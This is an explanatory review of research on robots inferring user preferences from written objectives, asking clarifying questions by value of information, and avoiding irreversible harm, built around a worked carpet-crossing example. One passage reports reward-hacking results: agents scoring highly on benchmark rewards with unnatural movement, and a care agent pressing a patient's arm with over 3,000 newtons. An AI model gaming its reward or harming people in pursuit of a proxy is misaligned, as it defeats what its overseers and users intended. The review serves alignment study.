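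### Whether designers can predict the robot's behaviour

Even in a known environment, the designer has to work out what an objective will make the robot do. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving 11 practitioners pairs of ready-made rewards for the Hungry Thirsty task and asking which better matched an expert's ranking of 12 recorded runs. With only the rewards and the recordings to go on, they picked the reward that trained better agents in 65% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Six of the 11 did no better than guessing. When they also saw a score for how closely each reward agreed with the expert's ranking, the success rate rose to 93%.

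The carpet example shows how much this matters. Suppose the test house did have a carpet. The β of 0.1 used so far implies that a user who minds dirt would almost always pick the objective that penalises it. A lower β implies that they would pick it less often.

| How often a user who minds picks the right objective | β | Probability that the user minds, given the omission | Robot's route |
|---|---|---|---|
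| 98.8% | 0.1 | 0.008 | Carpet |
| 95% | 0.067 | 0.03 | Carpet |
| 65% | 0.014 | 0.22 | Detour |

The robot should cross only if such users would get it right at least about 82% of the time. Choosing rewards for a hungry agent is a different task from noticing a dirty carpet, so the 65% doesn't carry over directly. That result still shows that trained people can fall well short of the reliability that a β of 0.1 implies.

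Writing a reward is harder than choosing one. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners with advanced degrees to set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land on a pad. Participants saw pairs of landings with the expert's preferred one marked, and could check whether their weights gave it the higher total. For the five who had only this information, agents trained on their final rewards landed on the pad an average of 20% of the time, with a standard error of 20 percentage points. With five people, this implies that one person's reward worked nearly every time and the other four almost never worked. For the six who also saw an alignment score, the average was 63%. Both groups tried hard, adjusting their weights about 50 and 44 times respectively.

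A single β describes a group like that poorly. IRD would do better with a separate β for each designer, but it can't estimate one from a single objective.

Participants in Ratner and colleagues' study did well, but their conditions were easier because they knew the desired route and could see the robot's new route after moving a slider. The practitioners in the two later studies never watched an agent trained on the reward they were considering, because training takes too long. IRD's assumption that the designer is competent seems most plausible for robots that plan quickly and can show the designer the result.

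When an agent learns its behaviour, the objective alone doesn't determine what the designer sees it do. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 reward functions for the Hungry Thirsty task and ranked the functions by how well the agents did. They then changed how much the agents valued later rewards and ranked the functions again. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.07, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Changing the learning algorithm usually had a similar effect.

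People adapt their rewards to the algorithm they are using. Booth and colleagues looked at 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts. Fifteen had earlier tried a reward that did much better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant had discarded a reward that kept an agent fed for about 138,000 steps of training, and submitted one that kept it fed for about 1,000 with the same algorithm. An IRD robot that assumed perfect planning would work out the behavior each objective ideally leads to, which the designer may never have seen.

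Users can also misjudge a robot that plans perfectly. Suppose someone assumes that household robots go around carpets. Both objectives then look equally good to that person, even with a carpet in the test house. The robot therefore learns nothing when the person leaves out the carpet, and the probability should stay at 0.3.

### Mistakes that follow a pattern

Many of the errors in the Hungry Thirsty study arose because participants set rewards by ranking how good it was to be in each condition, as 83% of them did. But an agent adds up its reward over time, so a modest reward it can collect at every step may outweigh a large one it has to work for. Only 30% of participants said anything that took this into account.

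One participant assigned a reward of 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both hungry and thirsty. The ranking is reasonable, but the agent can collect 0.3 at every step by staying at the water and drinking. If it leaves for food nine steps away, it has a 61% chance of being thirsty again when it arrives, so its best policy is to drink forever. Another participant warned against rewarding the agent for being hungry but not thirsty, then submitted a reward function that did so.

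IRD would wrongly conclude from the first participant's reward that the participant values drinking, because the reward makes the agent drink and IRD assumes that this behavior is close to what the participant wanted. Raising β, which means trusting the participant more, makes the error worse. A robot that treated the four numbers as a ranking would come much closer to what the participant meant.

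Collecting more objectives helps with random mistakes, which tend to cancel out, but not with mistakes a user makes out of habit. Suppose a user who never thinks about carpets writes separate objectives for two houses, each with a carpet on the short route. The robot treats the two omissions as independent evidence and lowers the probability that the user minds it crossing carpets from 0.3 to about 0.00015, even though the second omission adds no new information.

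Language models now write rewards too, so it is unclear whose preferences the objective reflects. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which a language model writes a reward, trains an agent on it, and revises it based on the results. Some of these methods select rewards by their benchmark score. In tests with simulated humanoids, 9 of 67 trained agents earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward for walking or crawling, but two of the researchers rated all nine unnatural. Agents that the researchers scripted to hop backwards or rock in place scored about as well, so the evidence of a problem doesn't rest on the ratings alone. In a simulated care task, an agent scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the arm with over 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

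A robot that applied IRD to one of these rewards would draw conclusions about a person who never chose that reward, and at best it would learn what the benchmark measures.

### Preferences the robot cannot represent

IRD can find the true reward only if it is among the candidates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a Lavaland robot that sees terrain as amounts of red, green and blue. Its candidate rewards are weighted sums of those amounts, and probably none of them matches how Alice feels about grass, dirt and lava. The robot would still compute a posterior, but every reward in it would be wrong.

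Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied how such gaps affect a robot that infers preferences from direct orders. At each step, a simulated person who knows the true reward but sometimes makes mistakes orders the robot to take an action. An obedient robot takes that action, while an inferring robot estimates the reward from all the orders so far and takes the action that scores best under its estimate.

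An inferring robot with a correct model does at least as well on average as an obedient one, because it can obey whenever obeying is best. It does better if the person makes mistakes, and it eventually follows only correct orders. The difference in reward between the two robots is called the *autonomy advantage*.

A robot that infers preferences can do worse than an obedient one when it lacks features that the person cares about. In simulations where the true reward depended on 10 features, robots that were missing some of them disobeyed too often. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often than they needed to, but still did better than an obedient robot. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few.

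The carpet example shows why missing features lead to disobedience. Suppose the user tells the robot to take the detour, and there is also a third, much longer route. If travel time is the robot's only feature, the best route under any reward it can represent is either the shortest or the longest, never the detour. The robot can explain the order only as a mistake, so it ignores the order and crosses the carpet.

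To catch this problem, Milli and colleagues propose the policy-mixing check that Carey considered. In their experiment, the robot obeyed the first ten orders and calculated how often a reward estimate based on each order alone would have led it to the same action. If the robot uses the *maximum-likelihood* estimate, the reward that makes the orders most probable, the actions should match nearly every time. If they don't, the robot is probably missing features, so it keeps obeying. The check raised the reward of robots with missing features and didn't hurt the others.

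The maximum-likelihood robot also acts the same way whatever it assumes about how often the person makes mistakes, because a different assumption rescales all its estimated weights without changing their proportions. That action can still be wrong. In the carpet example, when the test house has a carpet, the omission is more probable if the user doesn't mind, for any β above zero. A maximum-likelihood robot would therefore ignore the prior of 0.3 and always cross.

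Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should lean towards obedience until their models improve. This advice suits orders better than written objectives, because an order such as "take the detour" is about the house the robot is in now, while the user may have written the objective for a different house.

### Whether users are teaching

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) calls users *pedagogic* if they are trying to teach the robot and *literal* if they just want to get the task done. A robot can assume its user is either kind.

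In their example, a robot watches someone walk and tries to learn whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is allowed, a literal user is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a pedagogic user always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. Now the robot, which started out giving a 50% probability that grass is allowed, sees someone take the pavement. It lowers that probability to one third if it assumes the user is literal, and to zero if it assumes the user is pedagogic. If the user was literal, a robot that assumed a pedagogic user has become certain on weak evidence.

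Milli and Dragan prove that this is the worse way to be wrong. The proof compares each mismatch with a literal user and a robot that expects one:

1. If the user starts teaching and the robot doesn't change, the result is at least as good, because the user changes behaviour only in ways that help with that robot.
2. If the robot starts expecting a teacher and the user doesn't change, the result is at best equally good, because the robot was already responding in the best way to a literal user.

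In any game where the user and the robot share a payoff, a robot that mistakes a teacher for a literal user does at least as well as one that mistakes a literal user for a teacher.

They then used data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved through small grids. Each of the three tile colours was either safe or carried a points penalty. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. Others knew that a second person would learn from their route and that they would earn that person's points too. The robot had to guess which colours were safe. The robot that expected literal users did better with both groups, but the difference was not statistically significant for the people who were trying to teach.

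Part of the explanation is that people vary. The pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70% of the people in the teaching group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with that mixture, the accuracy of the robot that expected teachers fell to 90%, while the other robot's accuracy hardly changed. This accounts for only some of the gap, so people must also have departed from the model in ways the researchers didn't identify.

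A model that predicts people better won't necessarily fix this. Milli and Dragan give an example with nine observations. People with preference A did *x* twice and *y* once, and people with preference B did *y* twice and *z* four times. One model matches these frequencies exactly. Another wrongly predicts that people with preference B do *y* twice as often as *z*. The robot assumes that A and B are equally common, so under the accurate model it can't infer anything from *y*, and the probability it assigns to the right preference in all nine cases is 0.125. Under the inaccurate model it considers B more likely when it sees *y*, and the probability rises to 0.148. (The paper's printed formula for 0.148 has an extra factor of 2/3.) The inaccurate model does better because B is twice as common as A in the data, so the model's error partly cancels the error in the robot's prior.

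The experiment used demonstrations, but the proof also covers written objectives. IRD assumes that the designer wrote the objective for a robot that would follow it literally, which is the safer of the two assumptions being compared. Some users may learn that robots treat anything an objective leaves out as permitted, and start writing with that in mind. A robot that doesn't know whether its user has done this is still safer assuming that the user hasn't.

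### Separating preferences from mistakes

Under IRD's formula, a robot cannot learn what mistakes its user makes from observation alone, however long it observes. The true reward *t* and the parameter β affect the designer's choice only through the product β × V(*s*, *t*), which stays the same if the signs of both *t* and β are reversed. A person who wants clean carpets and chooses objectives well therefore writes the same objectives, with the same probabilities, as a person who wants dirty carpets and reliably chooses badly. The robot rules out the second person only because its builders assumed that β is positive.

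Armstrong and Mindermann argued in 2018 that, in general, a robot can't separate preferences from errors using behaviour alone, because many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour. For the carpet, the explanations that matter are more ordinary ones. The user may not mind dirt, or may mind but have been out of the room. To choose between them, the robot needs evidence about the user's attention, which the objective doesn't contain.

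Skalse and Abate, and separately Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, found that even small errors in a robot's model of a person can produce large errors in the reward it infers. Their results are about learning from behaviour such as demonstrations, but the carpet example shows how the same thing can happen with a written objective.

Suppose the carpet is an heirloom, so that dirtying it is worth −400 to a user who minds. With a β of 0.1, IRD assigns almost no probability to such a user watching the robot cross and leaving the objective unchanged. If the objective stays unchanged, the robot therefore becomes almost certain that the user doesn't mind, and crosses. But suppose 10% of the users who mind overlook the carpet, however valuable it is. The model is then wrong by 10 percentage points about one group of users. The correct probability that the user minds is about 0.0622, and crossing is worth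 10 − 410 × 0.0622 ≈ −15.5. Because the model assumes that people notice large harms more reliably than small ones, it makes the robot most confident when a mistake would do the most harm.

### How much error inference can tolerate

Defenders of inference can reply that people's mistakes are often regular enough to model, and that a robot with a good model can learn from them. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness, excessive optimism and an exaggerated sense of control, then had a robot infer their rewards from demonstrations. All but one of the types of bias, at some strength, made the demonstrations more informative than a perfectly rational person's, provided the robot knew about the bias.

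One of their tests shows how this can happen. A simulated driver merges into traffic, and the robot tries to tell which of four rewards the driver has. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in almost the same way under all four, so the robot learns almost nothing. A driver who plans only three steps ahead swerves off the road to overtake if speed matters enough to them and merges normally otherwise, so the robot gains about half of the information it was missing.

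In the same study, when the robot assumed that a biased person merely made random errors, its conclusions could be worse than if it had kept its prior. This assumption is the usual one, and IRD makes it too. The carpet example follows the same pattern, since a robot that ignored the objective would have stayed at 0.3 and taken the detour. But the robot often did much better when it assumed the right type of bias, even if it had the degree wrong. Chan and colleagues used no human participants and no written objectives, so their results show what a good model of bias could achieve but don't establish that such a model exists.

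The ranking habit that Booth and colleagues found would be an obvious bias to try modeling when inferring preferences from written rewards. A designer who ranks all four conditions in Hungry Thirsty reveals an order of preference among them, whereas a designer who only gives a reward of 1 for not being hungry gives no information about their preferences on thirst.

The robot can also allow for being wrong about its user. Suppose it is 90% sure that the user watched it cross a carpet in the test house, and assumes that otherwise the omission means nothing. The probability that the user minds is then about 0.04 instead of 0.008. If the robot is only 50% sure, that probability rises to about 0.16, and the robot takes the detour. It should cross only if it is at least 64% sure that the user was watching.

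Cautious planning adds some protection. When the probability of a reward that penalises dirt rises from 0.008 to 0.04, the chance that a worst-case planner draws at least one such reward in 20 samples rises from about 15% to about 56%. But neither measure helps if the robot's candidate rewards all omit what the user cares about. A planner that samples only rewards based on travel time will never draw one that protects the carpet, however many it samples.

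## When is a question worth its cost?

A question is worth asking if the robot expects the answer to improve its choice by more than asking costs. Decision theorists have studied this improvement since the 1960s and call it the *value of information*. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use it to decide when a language-model agent should interrupt its user:

value of information = average worth of the best action after hearing the answer − worth of the best action now

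The agent subtracts the cost of asking from this figure. It asks the question with the highest result, or acts at once if no result is above zero.

In the carpet example, at a probability of 0.3, the robot's best option without asking is the detour, worth 4. Acting after a truthful answer is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2, so asking gains 4.2, well above its cost of 1.

The gain from asking comes only from cases where the answer changes the robot's route. Before subtracting the cost of asking, this gain can't be negative, because the robot can hear the answer and still take the route it had planned. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) proves this, assuming that each answer is as likely as the robot thinks it is.

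| Probability that the user minds | Best choice without asking | Worth without asking | Worth after a truthful answer | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.008 | Carpet | 9.6 | 9.952 | 0.352 |
| 0.12 | Either | 4 | 9.28 | 5.28 |
| 0.3 | Detour | 4 | 8.2 | 4.2 |
| 0.5 | Detour | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| 0.9 | Detour | 4 | 4.6 | 0.6 |

At a cost of 1, the robot should ask whenever the probability that the user would refuse is between about 0.023 and 0.83. Below that range, the robot is sure enough to cross without asking, and above it, the user is so likely to refuse that the robot should take the detour without asking.

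The range depends on the stakes. Suppose the carpet is the heirloom from earlier, so dirtying it is worth −400 to a user who minds. At a probability of 0.008, the question now gains 404 × 0.008 ≈ 3.2, and the robot should ask. An agent that asks whenever its confidence falls below a fixed threshold, as many do, would treat the two carpets alike, because it is 99.2% confident in both cases.

Dong and colleagues compared the two approaches on four tasks: guessing an animal, diagnosing a disease from a patient's chat with a doctor, choosing a flight, and shopping from a vague request. A correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal guess. The value-of-information agent matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task, model and cost. It needed no tuning, while the confidence threshold had to be tuned separately for each task and cost. However,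 someone had to specify what success was worth and what a question cost, and the agent relied on a language model to estimate the probabilities.

### When the estimate is wrong

Suppose the robot puts the probability that the user minds it crossing the carpet at 0.008 when the right figure is 0.3, because the user was out of the room when it crossed the test carpet. It calculates that asking would gain only 0.352, less than the question's cost of 1, so it crosses without asking. With the right figure, crossing is worth −5 on average and asking first is worth 7.2, so the robot does 12.2 worse on average than if it had asked.

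A robot that makes the opposite mistake, believing the probability is 0.3 when it is 0.008, asks an unnecessary question and ends up with 8.95 instead of 9.6. With these numbers, the loss from underestimating the risk is almost 19 times the loss from overestimating it, so builders who are unsure of their user model should err towards the higher probability.

A robot can also include doubts about its user model in the calculation. As shown earlier, if it can't ask, it should cross only if it is at least 64% sure that the user was watching. If it can ask at a cost of 1, it should skip the question only if it is at least 95% sure. When it is 90% sure, the probability that the user minds is about 0.04, and asking gains about 1.75.

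This helps only with doubts the robot has been built to consider. If none of its candidate rewards involves carpets, it will assign zero value to a question about carpets. Errors in the robot's inference therefore carry over into its decisions about whether to ask.

The permission rule doesn't have this weakness, as long as the carpet is on the robot's list of features. If 0.008 is correct, a robot following the rule gives up 0.65 by asking, or 5.6 by taking the detour when it can't reach the user. Choosing questions by minimax regret doesn't require probabilities either, but it ranks questions against one another and doesn't show whether the best one is worth asking on average.

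### Learning more without choosing better

Many systems, including Mindermann and colleagues' Active IRD, choose questions by *information gain*, the expected drop in uncertainty. This often picks good questions, but it can rank them differently than the value of information would.

Asking about the carpet is most valuable when the two routes look equally good to the robot, which is not when it is most uncertain about the user. If the probability that the user minds is 0.5, a truthful answer removes 1 bit of uncertainty and is worth 3. At 0.12, where the routes are tied, the answer removes only about 0.53 bits, because the robot already expects the user not to mind, but it is worth 5.28.

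The gap widens when the robot has several things to ask about. Suppose it also thinks the user is equally likely to want the hall light on or off, and neither route goes near the switch. Asking about the light would yield 1 bit, compared with 0.88 bits for the carpet at a probability of 0.3. A robot that maximises information gain therefore asks about the light, then takes the detour because it has learned nothing about the carpet.

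Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues point out in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* that many sets of reward weights lead to the same behaviour, so questions that distinguish between them are wasted. A weight that matters in only a few unusual situations also adds as much to the robot's uncertainty as one that matters everywhere. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes the same criticism and proposes asking about the differences in reward between policies that could still be the best.

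Ellis and colleagues let the designer define when two reward functions are equivalent, for example when they rank a set of trajectories in the same order. The robot then picks the question expected to bring the remaining plausible reward functions closest to agreement by that standard. In tests that included a simulated assistive robot, this method did up to 85% better than choosing questions by information gain at learning rewards that carried over to a new setting. Simulated users answered the questions, and about 95% of their answers were consistent with their true rewards.

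An advantage of information gain is that a robot can calculate it without planning what it would do after each answer or knowing what tasks it will have later. A question about the hall light that doesn't help with today's task is still useful if tomorrow's task involves the light.

It can also work well when nearly everything the user might say bears on the task. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to ask questions on behalf of agents handling retail and airline requests. They rewarded each question by how much the exchange raised the probability the model assigned to the user's true goal. Across five agents, the trained model improved the success rate by 3.7% and added only 0.3 steps per task. In one comparison, the untrained model asked 4.2 questions per task and slightly lowered the success rate,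 while the trained model asked 1.3 and raised it from 15.4% to 17.8%.

The simulated users in training revealed a detail only if the question was specific and relevant. With more talkative users, the model could have earned its reward by asking vague questions. Deng and colleagues showed that asking questions chosen by information gain works better than not asking, but they didn't test choosing questions by their effect on the final result (the value of information).

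### REVOIR

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compare the two measures directly. Their system, REVOIR, treats a conversation as an assistance game, with the intent behind the user's request as the unknown. Before each turn, it works through these steps:

1. A language model proposes several possible intents and scores how well each fits the conversation so far. The scores become probabilities.
2. The model proposes several clarifying questions. For each one, it simulates the answer that a user with each intent would give, updates the probabilities, and drafts what it would do next.
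3. It scores those drafts against the possible intents, averages the scores, and subtracts the cost of the question and answer. The result is the value of asking.
4. It scores what it would do now in the same way. If the user can correct it afterwards, it adds what it expects to gain from a second attempt.
5. It asks its best question if asking has the higher value. Otherwise it acts.

In the carpet example, steps 3 and 4 would give 7.2 for asking and 4 for acting. In this procedure, a language model supplies every number that the example takes as given.

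The researchers first tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions. For instance, "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?" could refer to the 1947 film or the 1994 remake. A simulated user knew which was meant, and another language model scored the final answer from 0 to 1. The penalty for a message was zero up to a set number of words and rose beyond that. A variant called REIGN worked the same way but chose questions by information gain.

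With a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, REVOIR scored between 0.537 and 0.553 while asking about two to six questions, depending on the word limits. REIGN never exceeded 0.540, even when it asked nine. Answering immediately scored 0.495, and a model that rephrased the correct answer after seeing it scored 0.619, so there was little room for any method to do much better than the others. A simpler method that generated 20 responses and took a vote scored 0.564, but it processed more than three times as much text as the version of REVOIR that processed the most.

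With the larger GPT-5.4-mini, REIGN and a tuned confidence threshold came close to REVOIR's accuracy but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. Reasoning about value therefore mainly reduced interruptions, while improving accuracy slightly. Letting GPT-5.4-mini reason for longer without REVOIR's calculation didn't reliably help, and above the low reasoning setting the model asked very few questions.

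Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, allowed to reason and asked to answer directly, avoided the problem by listing the actors from several versions of the film. Its answers scored higher than those of any method that asked questions, though the scoring didn't penalise length. Covering every interpretation is sensible when the output is text and the user doesn't mind reading more, but a robot that has to reach the switch can take only one route.

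### Preferences at breakfast

The second test, *ADAPT* (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025), was closer to the problem a household robot faces. It used a text-based simulation of a home with 232 movable objects and eight breakfast tasks, such as making an omelet. Each of the 16 simulated users has about 14 preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food, and five or six of them apply to a typical task. The robot learns the preferences only by asking, and a program checks which ones it satisfied.

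Patel and colleagues also trained a "student" model to ask questions. A "teacher" model that knew the user's preferences showed what it would do at each step. If a question would have made the student more likely to choose the teacher's action, the researchers trained it to ask that question. Otherwise, they generally trained it to copy the action.

The table shows results for users whose preferences had not appeared in the training data or examples.

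| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| Patel and colleagues' trained model | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Always asks | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR without examples | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| REVOIR with examples of other users | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| Told every preference in advance | 65.5% | 0 |

For users who had appeared in the training data or examples, REVOIR satisfied 58.8% of preferences and the trained model 44.1%. REVOIR therefore did 13 to 15 percentage points better with about a fifth of the questions. The planner in the last row knew every preference and still violated about a third of them, which means much of the remaining failure was unrelated to asking questions.

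The value-of-information rule only partly explains the good results. The versions in the table estimate the probability of each preference separately. Other versions used the same rule for asking but tracked a handful of complete preference lists. Without examples of other users, they satisfied only 33% to 36% of preferences, no better than a standard agent that reasons step by step. Adding those examples improved every version. The rule worked well when the robot started with a good estimate of what people tend to want at breakfast, so it depended on inference, as in the carpet example.

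The comparison also isn't perfectly even, because REVOIR asked all its questions before starting to cook, while the other methods could ask along the way. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues consider this a disadvantage for REVOIR, since it couldn't look in the cupboards before deciding what to ask.

### Looking one question ahead

REVOIR assumes it will act as soon as it receives the next answer. This keeps the calculation manageable, but can make REVOIR undervalue questions that are useful only together.

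A robot that evaluates questions one at a time can miss questions that are useful only together. Suppose its short route passes through a door and past a box, and it needs permission for both. Each permission has an independent 0.7 chance of being granted. The short route is worth 10 with both permissions and −40 if either is missing, and the detour is worth 4. If the robot asks only about the door and the user agrees, the short route is still worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−40) = −5, so it takes the detour anyway. Asking about the door therefore appears worthless, as does asking about the box. A robot that looked two questions ahead would ask about the door, then about the box if the user agreed to the first. That plan is worth 6.94 before accounting for the questions. Each question subtracts 1, and the robot asks 1.7 on average, which leaves 5.24, compared with 4 for the robot that looks only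 one question ahead.

It could avoid the problem by asking about both in a single question. That is harder when the second question depends on the answer to the first. On ADAPT, REVOIR stopped after about two questions even though the researchers had set almost no penalty for asking. Two may have been enough, or REVOIR may have missed combinations like this one.

No real users took part in either test, but Nguyen-Hien and colleagues asked nine people to read finished conversations from the first test and judge whether the last answer would have satisfied them. These readers agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases. The simulated user was stricter. It rejected 18 answers, and the readers would have rejected only eight of those. Real users might therefore correct an agent less often than the simulation suggests.

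### Acting first and accepting corrections

So far the robot has had to get its route right the first time. If the user can easily correct a mistake, acting first may be the better way to learn what they want.

Suppose the dirt brushes off easily. A user who minds will call the robot back, and ends up only 2 worse off than if it had taken the detour from the start. At a probability of 0.3, crossing first is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6, compared with 7.2 for asking first. The robot pays for a question every time, but it pays for a correction only when it is wrong. Acting first is better when

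*p* × *L* < cost of the question

where *p* is the probability that the robot's first attempt is wrong and *L* is how much worse off the user is after a wrong attempt and its correction. With a *p* of 0.3 and a question that costs 1, *L* has to be below about 3.3. If the carpet is permanently stained, *L* is 44 and the left side is 13.2.

REVOIR asks fewer questions when the user can correct its answer, without any change to its method. In the CondAmbigQA test with the small model and the most generous word limits, it asked 5.6 questions on average when its first answer was final. When the user could correct it, it asked 2.6 questions and received 1.3 corrections, with about the same accuracy. The information-gain version still asked 8.5 questions and received 1.7 corrections. With the tightest limits, allowing corrections reduced REVOIR's questions from two to one, but the total of questions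 and corrections was slightly higher than when its first answer was final.

A wrong answer to a trivia question does no damage, so the experiment covers only the easiest case. The experiment also guarantees that the user checks every answer. Many side effects are harder to spot than a wrong answer, and a user who checks only whether the switch is off won't see the dirt on the carpet. If the user notices the dirt half the time, and unnoticed dirt becomes a permanent stain, the expected loss from crossing first is 0.3 × (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 44) = 6.9. In that case the robot should ask before crossing, even though the dirt would have been easy to remove.

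REVOIR's estimate of how often users will correct it is also crude. It sets the probability of a correction to 1 minus the probability of the most likely interpretation. When it assigns a high probability to the wrong interpretation, it therefore predicts that a correction is unlikely.

### Harm that cannot be undone

A robot cannot make up for a permanent mistake, and it may not know which actions are dangerous. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a choice between two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent that can learn only by trying cannot tell them apart beforehand, and if it tries the wrong one, it is stuck with low reward. Most theorems about learning agents avoid this problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake.

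The alternative is to let the agent ask a *mentor* what to do. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that faces *T* situations in a row. In each one, it either acts or asks, and the mentor responds with the action they would take. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, which the agent never observes. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of these probabilities, so small risks accumulate. An agent that takes a 0.1% risk 10,000 times has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe.

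Regret is the mentor's chance of staying safe minus the agent's. The researchers want both regret and the share of situations in which the agent asks for help to approach zero as *T* grows. An agent that achieved this would become nearly as safe as its mentor while asking for help less and less often.

As noted earlier, this is impossible in general. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, each with its own correct action, so asking in one region reveals nothing about the others. An agent that asks only occasionally has to guess in most regions. Each wrong guess carries a small risk, and over enough guesses a catastrophe becomes nearly certain, even though the mentor would never have caused one.

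The positive result needs two main assumptions. Under *local generalisation*, advice for one situation is almost as good in a similar one:

|μ(*x*, m(*x*)) − μ(*x*, m(*x′*))| ≤ *L* × distance between *x* and *x′*

Here m(*x*) is the mentor's action in situation *x*, μ is the probability that an action avoids catastrophe there, and *L* is now a constant that limits how fast the risk can change. The other assumption is that the mentor follows a fixed policy from a known set that is simple enough to learn from examples.

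The agent keeps a weight for each policy the mentor might be following. It asks the mentor at random moments and lowers the weights of policies that would have given a different answer. The rest of the time, it picks a policy according to the weights and takes that policy's action only if the mentor has recommended the same action in a close enough situation. If not, it asks. The weights limit how often the agent is wrong, and the check for a close situation limits how dangerous each error can be.

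In a 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues extend this to agents that also have to do a job. They prove that the average gap between the agent's reward and the mentor's shrinks to zero, even with no resets and unlimited possible states. Earlier results of this kind covered only a finite number of states, so an agent could eventually ask about each one. The extension works because an agent that avoids catastrophe about as well as its mentor also tends to end up in states about as good as the mentor's.

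How quickly questions become less frequent depends on *n*, the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. In the 2025 paper, the number of questions grows at most in proportion to *T*^((2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2)), where *T* is the number of decisions. Ignoring the other factors in the bound, this gives roughly 32,000 questions over a million decisions when *n* is 1, and roughly 530,000 when *n* is 10.

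| Dimensions | Growth in questions | Share of a million decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *T*^0.75 | 3% |
| 10 | *T*^0.955 | 53% |
| 100 | *T*^0.995 | 93% |

With ten dimensions, halving the share would take about four million times as many decisions. These are upper limits for the worst case, and a real agent might need far fewer questions, especially if it started with a record of past advice. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

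This agent asks when a situation is unfamiliar, so it doesn't need to estimate what the user wants, and an error like the 0.008 can't stop it from asking. It relies on measuring similarity correctly. The papers assume it does this perfectly, although reliably detecting unfamiliar inputs is still an open problem in machine learning. A robot that describes carpets by size and colour may be unable to tell an heirloom from the cheap rug it has permission to cross.

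The agent is also guaranteed only to be nearly as safe as the mentor it asks. If the mentor would have walked across the heirloom without a thought, the robot will learn to do the same.

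## How far can a user's answers be trusted?

Users can be as careless as mentors, but most of the carpet calculations so far assume that users answer without mistakes. A robot that relies on users' answers needs a user model too, because it has to assume how often those answers are wrong.

Suppose each answer is wrong with probability *e*, and the robot does whatever the user says. The probability that the user minds dirt is 0.3, as before. A mistaken refusal sends the robot on a detour that is worth 6 less than the carpet route, and a mistaken permission loses 44. Before its cost, asking is therefore worth

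0.7 × (10 − 6*e*) + 0.3 × (4 − 44*e*) = 8.2 − 17.4*e*

After subtracting 1 for the question, this exceeds the detour's 4 only if *e* is below about 0.18. If the carpet is the heirloom, and dirt on it is worth −400 to a user who minds, *e* must be below about 0.026.

| How the user answers | Worth of asking and obeying, after the cost |
|---|---|
| Always correctly | 7.2 |
| Wrongly 10% of the time | 5.5 |
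| Wrongly 25% of the time | 2.9 |
| Refuses by mistake 30% of the time, never allows by mistake | 5.9 |
| Allows by mistake 30% of the time, never refuses by mistake | 3.2 |
| Always says yes | −6 |

Mistaken permissions matter most. If the user says yes to everything, the robot crosses every time and ends up 10 worse off than if it had taken the detour without asking. A robot that knew this would ignore the answer, take the detour and lose only the 1 deducted for asking, but under Zhang and colleagues' permission rule it would still cross.

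Asking for confirmation helps only if the second answer is independent of the first. When *e* is 0.2, asking once is worth 3.7, slightly less than the detour. Suppose the robot asks again after every yes and crosses only if the second answer is also yes. If the user's mistakes are independent, this plan is worth about 4.5. If the user makes the same mistake both times, it is worth 3.1, because the second question lowers the plan's value without adding any information.

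### Options that look alike

Sometimes people answer wrongly because the options hardly differ. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate. If every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second seems equally likely, the robot could halve the range by asking whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1, but nobody could tell the two apart. The paper's robot avoids such questions by using the same information measure as Active IRD.

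In four simulated tasks, choosing questions this way cut the average number of wrong answers from 5.1–6.0 to 2.8–3.5. When the simulated users could also answer "about equal", the average fell to 1.1–1.7. People also found questions chosen this way easier to answer, in tests with 15 participants on two simulated tasks and 12 with a physical Fetch arm. Each participant answered 15 questions chosen by the new method and 15 chosen by an older one, in random order. In the simulated tasks, participants also preferred the behaviour that the robot learned from the new method's questions.

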